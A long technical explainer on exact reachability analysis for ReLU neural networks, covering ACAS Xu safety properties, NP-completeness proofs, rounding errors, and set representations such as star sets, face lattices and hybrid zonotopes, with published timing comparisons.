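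Simplifying the property by hand sometimes removes most of the combinations. Property 8 of the ACAS Xu networks concerns a drone that has just received the advice "weak left" while the vertical separation is large. Either "weak left" or "clear of conflict" must then have the lowest score. Each alternative is a polyhedron with four inequalities, and an unsafe output must violate at least one inequality from each, which gives 16 combinations. But if neither advisory has the lowest score, one of the other three scores below both, so three polyhedra with two inequalities each describe the whole unsafe region. Katz and colleagues found that the network violates this property after searching for about 11 hours.

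### Boundaries and strict inequalities

The complement of a set defined by "less than or equal to" is defined by strict inequalities, which standard linear programs can't include. In the example with the safe square, the output (2, 2) is on the edge of the square and is therefore safe. A program that tests for y1 ≥ 2 instead of y1 > 2 will find this output and wrongly return UNSAFE.

For a single inequality, the verifier can maximise y1 over each piece and compare the result with 2. If several strict inequalities must hold together, it can add a new variable s, replace each condition c·y > d by c·y ≥ d + s, and maximise s. Capping s at 1 ensures that a maximum exists. The strict inequalities have a common solution exactly when the largest s is positive. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) uses variables of this kind in a proof discussed below. Katz and colleagues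 note that extended versions of the simplex method handle strict inequalities directly.

A solver can relax the strict inequalities that describe the pieces without adding outputs the network can't produce. For example, Xiang and colleagues require z > 0 for the piece on which every neuron is on, and the solver can use z ≥ 0 instead.

A specification must also state whether a tie counts as a violation. Under the definitions above, a tie for the lowest score violates property 3 but not property 5. The software that compares the scores determines which advisory the aircraft would receive in a tie.

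### Recovering an input that breaks the rule

The 2017 algorithm returns only SAFE or UNSAFE, but an engineer who wants to repair a network also needs an input that produces the unsafe output. To provide one, the program has to store the activation pattern that produced each piece of the output set. For inputs with that pattern, the whole network is a single affine map F(x) = Mx + m. The verifier can then solve a linear program in x instead of y, with the inequalities of the input set, those of the activation pattern, and C(Mx + m) ≤ d as constraints. Every solution is an input that produces an unsafe output.

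For region A, the relevant piece is the segment. It comes from the inputs for which only the first neuron is on, where y1 = y2 = x1 + x2. The conditions are

−1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1, x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 − 1 ≤ 0, x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5.

The solutions form a triangle with corners (0.5, 1), (1, 0.5) and (1, 1), which covers 1/32 of the input square. One solution is x = (0.75, 0.75), with z = (1.5, −1), h = (1.5, 0) and y = (1.5, 1.5). This output lies exactly on the edge of region A, so a small rounding error could move it to the safe side. Maximising y1 under the same conditions gives the input (1, 1), whose output (2, 2) lies well inside the region.

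A program that has kept only the output polyhedra must work backwards from an output to the inputs that produce it. The output (1.5, 1.5) requires h = (1.5, 0), so z1 = 1.5, while z2 can be any number up to zero. Every input on the line segment from (0.5, 1) to (1, 0.5) produces this output. In a deeper network, each layer with switched-off neurons leaves a range of possible values in the same way, and the program may have to search through many combinations.

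### Checking pieces as they appear

The 2017 algorithm processes all polyhedra through each layer before starting the next, and tests for intersection at the end. A program can also follow one polyhedron through to the last layer, test the resulting piece, discard it, and return to the most recent cut to process the part it set aside. It stops as soon as it finds a piece that intersects the unsafe region. For region A, it needs only one test if it happens to start with the inputs for which only the first neuron is on.

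A SAFE verdict still requires checking every piece, but this order saves memory. If the program processes one neuron at a time, each cut leaves one part to store for later, so the program never stores more parts than there are unstable neurons along the current path. For an ACAS Xu network, that is at most 300 parts, however many pieces the output set has.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

Testing one piece is easy because algorithms can solve any linear program in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The number of pieces is what makes the full check hard. The decision problem is to determine, given a network, an input polyhedron and an unsafe polyhedron, whether any input in the first polyhedron produces an output in the second.

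The problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Katz and colleagues proposed the violating input itself as this proof. Sälzer and Lange noticed a gap in the argument, because an input is a list of real numbers and those numbers might need an enormous number of digits. They use the activation pattern as the proof instead. Given the right pattern, a computer can confirm that a violating input exists by solving one linear program. A solvable linear program with rational coefficients always has a solution of moderate length, so a violating input of moderate length exists too.

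It remains to show that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Katz and colleagues do this by translating 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "X1 or not X2 or X3", and the task is to make every clause true by choosing a value for each variable. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and computes the following:

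- "not x" is 1 − x;
- "x1 or x2 or x3" is 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3), which equals 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 if all are 0;
- the output is the sum of the results for all m clauses, which equals m only if every clause is true.

Let the unsafe region be all outputs of at least m. If every input is restricted to 0 or 1, the network can produce an unsafe output exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve 3-SAT, and every other problem in NP, quickly.

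An input polyhedron that contains 0 and 1 also contains the fractions between them, so the translation needs another component to exclude these fractions. For each input x, Katz and colleagues added the expression ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε), where ε is a small number, and required its value to lie between 0 and ε. They claimed that only values of x close to 0 or 1 meet this requirement, but according to Sälzer and Lange, every x between 0 and 1 meets it. This undermines the proof, because if every input is ½, the three terms in each clause add up to 1.5 and every clause counts as true, whatever the formula.

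Sälzer and Lange repair the proof by requiring ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½ to be zero, which happens only if x is 0 or 1. The theorem of Katz and colleagues is therefore correct, despite the error in their published proof.

The check can be hard even for shallow networks with simple specifications. Sälzer and Lange (2021) showed in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that a single hidden layer is enough. The 2022 journal version builds a one-output network from a Boolean formula. For inputs in the unit cube, the output is at most half the number of variables, and it reaches this bound only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. Deciding whether a single output can reach a threshold is therefore NP-hard. The problem stays hard even if the weights and biases take only three values, one negative, one zero and one positive.

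A violating input is a short proof that a network is unsafe, but not every safe network has a comparably short proof of safety unless NP = coNP, which is widely believed to be false.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of inputs, and Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) give strong evidence in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that no algorithm can avoid a similar growth in running time. Listing all the regions on which a network is affine takes time of roughly n^(hd), for h hidden layers of at most n neurons and d inputs. They prove that this is essentially the best possible in the worst case, assuming the exponential time hypothesis (roughly, that 3-SAT takes exponential time). The exponent must depend on the number of inputs even for one hidden layer. It must also depend on the depth, and the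 problem is NP-hard even with a single input if the number of layers can grow.

Froese and colleagues also prove that approximating a network's largest output within any constant factor is NP-hard. Fast methods that overestimate the output set therefore cannot guarantee bounds close to the true ones for every network.

Soltanalian (2026), in the technical report *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, argues that adding a little random noise to the weights does not make every network easy to verify. Noise was another hope for avoiding the hard cases because they might have depended on finely tuned weights, and because noise of this kind explains why the simplex method is fast in practice despite some very slow artificial examples. The report translates into networks formulas for which it is already hard to tell whether all clauses can be true together or at most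 nine tenths of them. With m clauses, the network's largest output is at least m/60 above or below the threshold. The effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) on each weight it is smaller than the gap, and it changes the answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). A sound and complete verifier that was fast on average for all such noisy networks would solve every problem in NP quickly with the help of random numbers, which most researchers consider impossible.

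### What the hardness results mean in practice

These theorems all concern the worst case, and their proofs use networks built to encode a logical puzzle. Soltanalian states that the result does not show that typical trained networks are hard to check. For an ACAS Xu network, n^(hd) is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹, but Tran and colleagues found at most 345 pieces in their experiments with this kind of network over the input sets of properties 3 and 4.

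The procedure of Katz and colleagues, called Reluplex, does not build the output set. It looks directly for a violating input and splits a ReLU neuron into its two cases only when it has to. They often observed that after splitting about 10% of the neurons, the bounds on the others were tight enough to fix all of them as on or off. The cost still depended heavily on the property:

| Property | Networks proved safe | Average time per network | Average number of splits | Networks unsolved |
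|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (distant, slow intruder) | 41 | 2.7 hours | 37,000 | 4 |
| 3 (intruder ahead, approaching) | 42 | 11 minutes | 1,240 | 0 |
| 4 (intruder ahead, moving away) | 42 | 5 minutes | 570 | 0 |

The check of property 7 also timed out on the one network it was run on. Property 7's input set covers almost every position and direction of the intruder, whereas the input sets of properties 3 and 4 are small.

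No known complete method is fast on every network. We can't tell from NP-completeness whether a particular network will be easy to verify, and success on small networks is weak evidence about larger ones.

### What a verdict covers

A SAFE or UNSAFE verdict applies only to one function, one input set and one unsafe region. Property 3 covers intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, so proving it does not show what the network does at 1,400 feet. An UNSAFE verdict shows that at least one input leads to a forbidden output, but not how common such inputs are or whether the aircraft would ever encounter them.

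The specification may also be wrong. Under property 2, "clear of conflict" must never have the highest (worst) score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found violations in 35 of the 36 networks they tested. They report that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away.

The weights are also fixed. Retraining the network, or rounding its weights to save memory, produces a different function that needs its own proof. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that verifying a whole range of weights at once is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which researchers believe is harder than the problems in NP. This holds even for very simple networks and very narrow ranges, at least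 when the same uncertain parameter can appear in two places. The difficulty comes from multiplying one unknown by another, so it does not depend on the ReLU.

### Rounding errors and remedies

Floating-point rounding can be especially harmful for flat pieces. In the example network, the inequalities y1 − y2 ≤ 0 and y2 − y1 ≤ 0 together define the line that contains the segment. If rounding changes the second one to y2 − y1 ≤ −10⁻⁹, no point satisfies both, so the segment disappears and the verifier reports that the network is safe against region A.

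Linear-programming solvers reduce the risk of a false SAFE verdict by accepting points that violate an inequality by a small tolerance, often about a millionth. But the tolerance can also cause false alarms. If the unsafe region were y1 ≥ 2.0000005, a solver might accept the output (2, 2) as unsafe. A false alarm is easy to detect by running the network on the proposed input. A false SAFE verdict is more dangerous because it comes with no input to test.

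Computing with exact fractions would avoid both errors, but it is usually at least ten times slower, and a large network can require millions of steps. Katz and colleagues tried to keep the rounding error small instead. Their program measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 simplex steps. If the error exceeded 10⁻⁶, the program recalculated its table of equations from the original one. Most experiments needed at most two recalculations.

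A stricter remedy is to round the bounds outward at every operation. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025) describes a tool that replaces each result with two floating-point numbers, one at or below the true value and one at or above it, so the final bounds contain the exact result despite rounding. PyRAT offers this mode only on CPUs, and users can switch it off for speed. Because PyRAT computes over-approximations anyway, the extra width makes the bounds somewhat less precise but creates no new kind of error.

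Another remedy is to check the solver's work afterwards. If a list of linear inequalities has no solution, Farkas' lemma guarantees that some of them can be multiplied by non-negative numbers and added to give a contradiction. For region C and the segment, adding −y1 ≤ −1.4, y2 ≤ 0.6 and y1 − y2 ≤ 0 gives the contradiction 0 ≤ −0.8. A small separate program can check this sum in exact fractions without relying on the solver. A complete proof of safety needs such a sum for every piece and for every activation pattern that the verifier discarded as empty, so it can be very long.

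Even a correct proof about real numbers may not hold for the deployed network, because the network's own arithmetic rounds. The result can depend on the order in which a computer adds numbers. For example, in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ is 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 is 1. An attacker can design a network that exploits such differences so that the verifier's result is wrong for the deployed network.

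The proof also holds for the deployed program if the reachable set is farther from the unsafe region than any error the program can make. For region B, the margin in y1 is 0.25, far more than rounding could produce in such a small network. The safe square with y1 ≤ 2 leaves no margin because the output (2, 2) lies on its edge.

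## Which ways of storing the pieces make the exact computation faster?

The exact method's running time depends on the number of pieces and the time each piece takes, which depends heavily on how the program stores the piece. With a plain list of inequalities, the program can cut a piece quickly, but applying an affine map is slow because the program has to eliminate coordinates or convert the inequalities to corners and back.

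In *NNV*, which describes a MATLAB verification toolbox, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) say that polyhedra don't scale to larger networks mainly because of affine maps and these conversions. The computation also has to solve linear programs to decide whether a neuron is unstable.

The methods below compute the same exact set but store its pieces differently, which doesn't remove the exponential growth in the worst case.

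### Star sets

A star set has the form

{ c + Vα : Cα ≤ d }.

The vector c is the centre, the columns of V are the basis vectors, and α is a list of weights, which must satisfy the linear inequalities Cα ≤ d. Any polyhedron can take this form, with c = 0 and V = I. Write c_i for the i-th entry of c and V_i for the i-th row of V, so that the i-th coordinate of a point in the star is c_i + V_i α. The exact method then needs three operations:

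- To apply weights W and biases b, replace c by Wc + b and V by WV. The constraints on α stay the same, since W(c + Vα) + b = (Wc + b) + (WV)α.
- To cut the set at z_i = 0, add one row to the constraints. The part where neuron i is on gets −V_i α ≤ c_i, and the part where it is off gets V_i α ≤ −c_i. The centre and the basis vectors stay the same.
- To switch neuron i off, set c_i and every entry of V_i to zero.

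None of these requires finding corners or eliminating variables. The algorithm otherwise follows the neuron-by-neuron procedure for polyhedra, as *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) describes in detail.

For the example network, the input square is the star with centre (0, 0), V = I and −1 ≤ α1, α2 ≤ 1, so the weights α1 and α2 equal the inputs x1 and x2. The first layer moves the centre to (0, −1) and changes the rows of V to (1, 1) and (1, −1). This star is the diamond found earlier, but the program didn't have to compute its corners or sides.

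The first neuron computes z1 = α1 + α2, which can have either sign, so the program cuts the star in two. The "on" part gains the constraint α1 + α2 ≥ 0 and is otherwise unchanged. The "off" part gains α1 + α2 ≤ 0, and its first row of V becomes (0, 0). (The first entry of the centre is already zero.) The second neuron cuts each part again, at α1 − α2 = 1. After the output layer, there are four stars:

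| Neurons on | Constraints added to the square | Centre | Rows of V |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | α1 + α2 ≥ 0, α1 − α2 ≥ 1 | (−1, 1) | (2, 0) and (0, 2) |
| first only | α1 + α2 ≥ 0, α1 − α2 ≤ 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) and (1, 1) |
| second only | α1 + α2 ≤ 0, α1 − α2 ≥ 1 | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) |
| neither | α1 + α2 ≤ 0, α1 − α2 ≤ 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) and (0, 0) |

These are the triangle, the two segments and the point from the earlier calculation. To check region A (y1 ≥ 1.5) against the second star, the program adds α1 + α2 ≥ 1.5 to the constraints. Because the weights started out as the inputs, this is the same linear program that recovered an unsafe input earlier. Tran and colleagues use this link between a star's weights and the inputs in NNV to return the complete set of counterexamples.

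Stars also keep the linear programs small. A hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network has 50 neurons, so a polyhedron of its values lies in 50 dimensions, although the polyhedron is at most five-dimensional. A star describes the same set with only five weights, and applying a layer to it takes about 15,000 multiplications. Stars make flat pieces less sensitive to rounding errors too. The segment in the table is flat because the two rows of V are equal, whereas a description by inequalities would need an opposing pair, which a rounding error could make contradictory.

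### Avoiding linear programs with cheap checks

The slowest remaining step is finding which neurons are unstable. For each neuron, this means solving two linear programs, one for the minimum and one for the maximum of c_i + V_i α under the constraints. One path through the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network can therefore require 600 linear programs.

NNV first roughly estimates each neuron's input from the range of each weight, ignoring the other constraints. For the smaller input square considered earlier, with both inputs between 0 and 0.5, this estimate shows that neither neuron can change state, so no linear program is needed. In other cases the estimate is too loose. Suppose a star has the constraint α1 + α2 ≤ 0 and a neuron in a later layer receives α1 + α2 − 0.5. This neuron is always off, but with each weight between −1 and 1 the estimate runs from −2.5 to 1.5. NNV then has to solve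 a linear program to find that no cut is necessary, which takes longer but keeps the result exact.

Stanley Bak's tool nnenum combines stars and fast checks with the depth-first order described earlier, following each piece to the last layer before moving to the next. A later version tries an over-approximation first and splits further only if the result is inconclusive. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) classifies the work of Bak and colleagues on exact star sets as practical software engineering, and the mathematics of the star is unchanged.

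### How much stars save

According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, the original 2019 star-set paper reported that its exact method was on average over 70 times faster than the polyhedron method on ACAS Xu networks, and almost 19 times faster than Reluplex. In the later NNV experiments, the polyhedron method timed out on most of the networks, and Tran and colleagues left it out of the comparison.

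For three networks, we can compare the detailed NNV results for property 3 with the polyhedron timings given earlier. Both experiments used four cores of a desktop computer.

| Network | Pieces, polyhedra | Pieces, stars | Time, polyhedra (seconds) | Time, stars (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-4 | 345 | 345 | 4,636 | 2.43 |
| 2-9 | 188 | 188 | 2,136 | 2.13 |
| 5-9 | 107 | 107 | 1,036 | 2.03 |

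The two programs found the same number of pieces each time, which is good evidence that both divide the input set correctly. The stars were between 500 and 1,900 times faster, far more than the average of 70, perhaps because NNV contains an improved star algorithm that solves fewer linear programs.

These three networks are also among the easiest for property 3. Network 1-1 has 70,631 pieces over the same input set and took 398 seconds. Five of the 45 networks account for 70% of the total time. On the hardest networks, the program completed a little under 200 pieces per second, so the time depends mostly on the number of pieces.

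### Face lattices

If the corners of a piece are stored, the software can check whether a neuron cuts the piece by computing the neuron's value z_i at each corner, without solving a linear program. If some values are positive and others negative, the boundary z_i = 0 passes through the piece. Otherwise, the neuron is stable there. The difficulty is that the software also has to find the corners of the two parts after each cut.

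Yang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices*, solve this by storing every face of the piece. The faces of a tetrahedron, for example, are its four corners, six edges and four triangular sides, and the tetrahedron itself also counts as one. The face lattice records all of them and which ones contain which. When a boundary cuts the piece, the program goes through these steps:

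1. Find the edges whose two ends have opposite signs, or that have an end exactly on the boundary.
2. Follow the containment links upwards to find every larger face that the boundary meets.
3. For each face that the boundary cuts through, create a new face one dimension lower: a cut edge gives a new corner, and a cut side gives a new edge.
4. Link the new faces in the same way as the faces they came from, and divide everything between the two parts.

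Applying weights and biases moves the corners but doesn't change the links. Yang and colleagues avoid moving the corners by storing the part of the input set that leads to a piece, together with the affine map that produces the piece from it, and translating each neuron's boundary back into the input space. A star whose weights are the inputs contains the same affine map, but it describes the part of the input set by inequalities, while a face lattice describes it by faces.

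In the example network, the inputs for which both neurons are on can be found using only arithmetic on corners. At the corners (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) of the input square, z1 = x1 + x2 equals 2, 0, 0 and −2, so the first neuron cuts the square along a diagonal. It is on in the triangle with corners (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), where z2 = x1 − x2 − 1 equals −1, 1 and −3. The second neuron therefore cuts the two edges that meet at (1, −1). On the edge from (1, −1) to (1, 1), z2 falls from 1 to −1 and reaches zero halfway, at (1, 0). On the edge from (1, −1) to (−1, 1), it falls from 1 to −3 and reaches zero a quarter of the way along, at (0.5, −0.5). Both neurons are on in the triangle with corners (1, −1), (1, 0) and (0.5, −0.5).

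The same cutting operation finds unsafe inputs. Yang and colleagues translate the boundary of the unsafe region back into the input space and use it to cut each part of the input set. For network 1-2, they found that the inputs violating property 2 form a union of 104 polytopes.

The number of inputs limits the method, because a cube in n dimensions has 3ⁿ faces, which is 243 for five inputs and 59,049 for ten. Yang and colleagues say that the face lattice becomes complicated for high-dimensional polytopes and that they would like a more concise representation.

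With few inputs, however, the method copes with thousands of neurons. On a set of smaller test problems, the program used the following times:

| Inputs | Hidden neurons | Pieces | Face lattices (seconds) | NNV, exact stars (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 in one layer | 16,760 | 25 | 635 |
| 2 | 1,000 in one layer | 192,709 | 803 | over 10 hours |
| 3 | 1,427 in total | 25,312 | 449 | 1,824 |
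| 3 | 3,057 in total | 462,833 | 20,033 | over 10 hours |

A layer with two inputs can produce at most 125,251 pieces if it has 500 neurons and 500,501 if it has 1,000, according to the formula for how many regions lines can divide a plane into. These networks reach 13% and 39% of those limits.

Because the pieces are independent, they can be processed in parallel. Yang and colleagues compute the first few layers in one process and distribute the resulting pieces once. Each process then computes the remaining layers for its share. Distributing the pieces again at every layer added a lot of overhead when there were many pieces, because Python copied the main program's memory to every new process each time.

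### Facet-vertex matrices

A facet-vertex matrix is a smaller alternative to the face lattice. It has one row for each facet (a face one dimension below the polytope, such as a side of a cube) and one column for each corner. An entry is 1 if the corner lies on the facet and 0 otherwise. For the ten-dimensional cube, the matrix has 20 rows and 1,024 columns, or 20,480 one-bit entries, while the face lattice has 59,049 faces and almost 400,000 links between them.

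The program can recover the edges from the matrix when it needs them. If every corner of a d-dimensional polytope lies on exactly d facets, an edge joins two corners exactly when they share d − 1 facets. In a square, for example, neighbouring corners share one side and opposite corners share none. When a cut crosses an edge, the new corner lies on the cut and on the facets that the edge's two ends share. If a cut passes through an existing corner, that corner can end up on more than d facets, and the rule may fail. The matrix still has a column for every corner, so it doesn't help when all 784 pixels of an image can vary.

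### A vertex-based method with a gap

Zago, Camponogara and Antonelo (2023), in *Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks*, store only the corners of each polytope. For each layer, their exact algorithm applies the weights and biases to every corner and finds which pairs of corners are joined by an edge. It computes the points where an edge crosses one of the boundaries z_i = 0, adds the origin if the polytope contains it, and groups all these points by activation pattern. It then applies the ReLU to each group and removes the points that are no longer corners.

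To find the edges, the algorithm solves a separate optimisation problem for each pair of corners. It tests whether the midpoint of the pair is a weighted average of a set of corners that doesn't include both. If it is, no edge joins the pair. An ACAS Xu input box has 32 corners, and so 496 pairs, and the algorithm repeats the test for every piece at every layer. The face lattice avoids these tests by storing the edges with each piece.

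As published, the algorithm isn't exact when a layer has more than two neurons. For example, if a layer has three neurons with z = x and each input lies between −1 and 1, the inputs that switch all three neurons on form the cube from 0 to 1, which has eight corners. The algorithm finds (1, 1, 1), which is a corner of the original cube, the origin, and the points (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), where edges of the original cube cross a boundary. It misses (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) because two boundaries meet there in the middle of a face, away from any edge.

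The five points it finds all satisfy z3 ≤ z1 + z2, and so do their weighted averages. The layer's output for the input (0.1, 0.1, 0.9) is the same vector, which violates this inequality. The groups for the other activation patterns can't contain it either, because every point in them has at least one coordinate equal to zero. The computed set is therefore too small, and the algorithm would miss an unsafe region around this output. The proof is correct for one boundary but extends the result to several "by induction" without including the new edges that each cut creates. Cutting at one boundary at a time and updating the edges after each cut would fix the error. The algorithm gives the right answer for the example network, where a layer has only two neurons.

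If the program follows the published pseudocode, its SAFE verdicts are not proofs. Zago and colleagues report that it found 43 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks safe for property 1 and did not finish on the other two within 24 hours. These verdicts are probably right, since Yang and colleagues found all 45 networks safe. But the speed is hard to interpret, because an algorithm that misses corners, and perhaps whole pieces, has less to compute.

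### Moving from cell to cell in the input space

All the methods so far push sets through the network layer by layer. Vincent and Schwager (2020), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, start from a single input instead. Running the network on that input gives an activation pattern, which determines the cell containing the input (one linear inequality per neuron) and the affine map the network computes there. The program checks this cell, moves to the neighbouring cells that share a wall with it, and repeats until it has visited every cell in the input set.

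Suppose the search in the example network starts at (0.5, 0.25), where only the first neuron is on. The cell is the part of the square with x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 1, and the output there is y1 = y2 = x1 + x2. For region A, the program finds that y1 can reach 1.5, so it stops after one cell and returns UNSAFE. For region B (y1 ≥ 2.25), it has to continue. Crossing x1 + x2 = 0 leads to the cell where both neurons are off, and crossing x1 − x2 = 1 leads to the cell where both are on. The fourth cell borders both. None of the four cells produces an output in region B, so the network is safe.

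Most of a cell's inequalities are redundant because other neurons' boundaries lie closer. To find the ones that bound the cell, the algorithm maximises each inequality's left-hand side subject to the others and checks whether it can exceed its limit. In the worst case, this requires solving one linear program per neuron. Vincent and Schwager first compute a bounding box around the cell and use it to identify about 90% of the redundant inequalities without this test.

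Crossing a wall can switch other neurons besides the one whose boundary it is. For instance, a second-layer neuron in the example network might receive u = h1 − 2h2. In the cell where both first-layer neurons are off, u is zero everywhere, so this neuron has no boundary there. After the program crosses x1 + x2 = 0 into the cell where the first neuron is on, u equals x1 + x2 and the second-layer neuron is on too. The program therefore goes through the layers in order and recomputes the state of every neuron that had no boundary in the old cell or whose boundary also lies along the wall.

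Once the program has checked a cell, it can move the cell's inequalities and affine map out of memory and keep only the activation pattern, which is 300 bits long for an ACAS Xu network. It needs the patterns to identify cells it has already visited.

Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021), in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, organise the search by layer. They visit the cells formed by the first layer, then the smaller cells that the second layer forms within each one, and so on. Two cells count as neighbours only if they lie in the same larger cell. All earlier neurons then have the same state in both, so moving between the two means switching one neuron. In one example, a network with two inputs and hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons has 20 cells at the first level and 41 at the second. Xu and colleagues prove that their search reaches every cell in a bounded region,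 which earlier methods that moved between cells by random sampling could not guarantee.

### Hybrid zonotopes

A hybrid zonotope stores all the pieces in one object. An ordinary zonotope is the set of points you can reach by adding weighted vectors to a centre, where each weight can take any value from −1 to 1. A hybrid zonotope adds weights that can only be −1 or 1, and linear equations that the weights must satisfy. Each choice of values for the two-valued weights gives one polytope, possibly empty, so k two-valued weights can describe up to 2ᵏ polytopes.

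These weights can record whether neurons are on or off. For the first neuron of the example network, z1 lies between −2 and 2. Let δ1 be 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. (A weight β of −1 or 1 gives this as δ1 = (1 + β)/2.) Then h1 = ReLU(z1) is equivalent to

h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ z1, h1 ≤ 2δ1, h1 ≤ z1 + 2(1 − δ1).

With δ1 = 1, the second and fourth conditions force h1 = z1. With δ1 = 0, the first and third force h1 = 0. Extra weights can turn these inequalities into the equations that the format requires. For the second neuron, where z2 lies between −3 and 1, the last two conditions become h2 ≤ δ2 and h2 ≤ z2 + 3(1 − δ2). The example network's reachable set then needs two two-valued weights instead of four separate pieces. An ACAS Xu network needs at most 300 two-valued weights, however many pieces its reachable set has.

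The program still has to split cases when it checks the set against an unsafe region, because it must then solve a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solvers begin by allowing δ1 and δ2 to be fractions. For region B, this gives a maximum y1 of 2.5, which is above the limit of 2.25, so the solver can't yet rule the region out. It then fixes δ2 and finds that y1 is at most 2 whether δ2 is 0 or 1, even though δ1 can still be a fraction. Region B is therefore unreachable, and the solver has examined two cases instead of four.

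In a large network, this can save a great deal or very little, depending on how tight the fractional bounds are, and the worst case is still exponential. Getting the pieces themselves, for example to plot them, still requires listing the possible combinations. The compact form is most useful when a program applies the network many times in a row, as in a control loop.

### Comparing the timings

The published results for exact analysis of ACAS Xu networks come from different experiments:

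| Method | Property | Networks decided | Total time (seconds) | Processors used | Timed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars (NNV) | 3 | 45 of 45 | 1,371 | 4 | Tran and colleagues |
| Stars (NNV) | 4 | 45 of 45 | 470 | 4 | Tran and colleagues |
| Stars (NNV) | 1 | 14 of 45 | over 711,271 | 8 | Yang and colleagues |
| Stars (NNV) | 3 | 45 of 45 | 7,457 | 8 | Yang and colleagues |
| Stars (NNV) | 4 | 45 of 45 | 1,157 | 8 | Yang and colleagues |
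| Face lattices | 1 | 45 of 45 | 31,312 | 8 | Yang and colleagues |
| Face lattices | 3 | 45 of 45 | 511 | 8 | Yang and colleagues |
| Face lattices | 4 | 45 of 45 | 296 | 8 | Yang and colleagues |
| Corners only | 1 | 43 of 45 | not given | not given (40 available) | Zago and colleagues |
| Cell to cell | 3 | 4 of 4 | 52 | 1 | Vincent and Schwager |
| Face lattices | 3 | 4 of 4 | 39 | 1 | Vincent and Schwager |

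Yang and colleagues stopped each run after 5 hours and Zago and colleagues after 24. The undecided networks in the table are all time-outs.

The fairest comparison is Yang and colleagues' test of face lattices against stars. The face-lattice program and NNV, which uses stars, both computed the complete output set on the same computer, with eight processes and the same time limit. The face-lattice program was about 15 times faster on property 3 and 4 times faster on property 4. On property 1, which has a much larger input set, it finished all 45 networks, while NNV timed out on 31. But NNV was about five times slower on property 3 than in its own paper, despite having twice as many processes on the same model of processor. Neither paper explains the difference. Against the times in NNV's own paper, the face-lattice program is only 2.7 times faster on property 3 and 1.6 times faster on property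 4. The programs also use different languages, as NNV runs in MATLAB and the face-lattice program in Python.

Comparisons with Reluplex are less fair because Yang and colleagues ran it without parallel processing and it doesn't compute the output set. Reluplex took 28,454 seconds on property 3.

Vincent and Schwager gave every program a single core of a 2013 laptop, but they tested only four networks:

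| Network | Verdict on property 3 | Cell to cell (seconds) | Face lattices (seconds) | Reluplex (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-7 | UNSAFE | 0.01 | 6.66 | 2.15 |
| 1-8 | UNSAFE | 0.01 | 5.45 | 4.32 |
| 3-8 | SAFE | 19.72 | 9.35 | 231.28 |
| 5-6 | SAFE | 31.92 | 17.28 | 366.39 |

The cell-by-cell search took about twice as long as face lattices on the safe networks and was hundreds of times faster on the unsafe ones. The speedup on unsafe networks is weak evidence that the search finds rare violations quickly. On the safe networks, it needed about 0.03 seconds per cell, estimated from NNV's counts of pieces. A time of 0.01 seconds on an unsafe network therefore suggests that the first cell searched was already unsafe, so a few ordinary test runs might have found the violation too.

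Zago and colleagues compared their algorithm with a Julia implementation of Xiang and colleagues' method, which Liu and colleagues call ExactReach. ExactReach timed out on all 45 networks for property 1, as did NSVerify, which translates the whole network into a mixed-integer program, much as a hybrid zonotope does.

Computing the whole output set can take much longer than reaching a verdict. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the face-lattice program took 31,312 seconds on property 1. ReluVal, a tool that bounds the outputs with intervals and splits the input ranges when the bounds are too loose, took 467. Property 2 has the same input set, so the face-lattice program could reuse the output sets it had already computed and took only 255 more seconds, while ReluVal had to start again and took 28,019. The totals for the two properties were 31,567 seconds for face lattices and 28,486 for ReluVal,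 so computing the exact set may save time overall when there are several properties to check on the same inputs.

All these measurements date from 2020 to 2023. The computation with face lattices took an average of 11 seconds per network on property 3 and 696 seconds on property 1, while the 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu problem.

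## How can sampled runs of the network give a guaranteed output set?

The exact method works because a ReLU network is affine on each piece of its input set. Many networks, especially in control systems, instead use smooth activation functions, commonly tanh, which rises from −1 to 1, or the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1. These functions bend straight edges into curves, so the reachable set is usually not a union of polyhedra.

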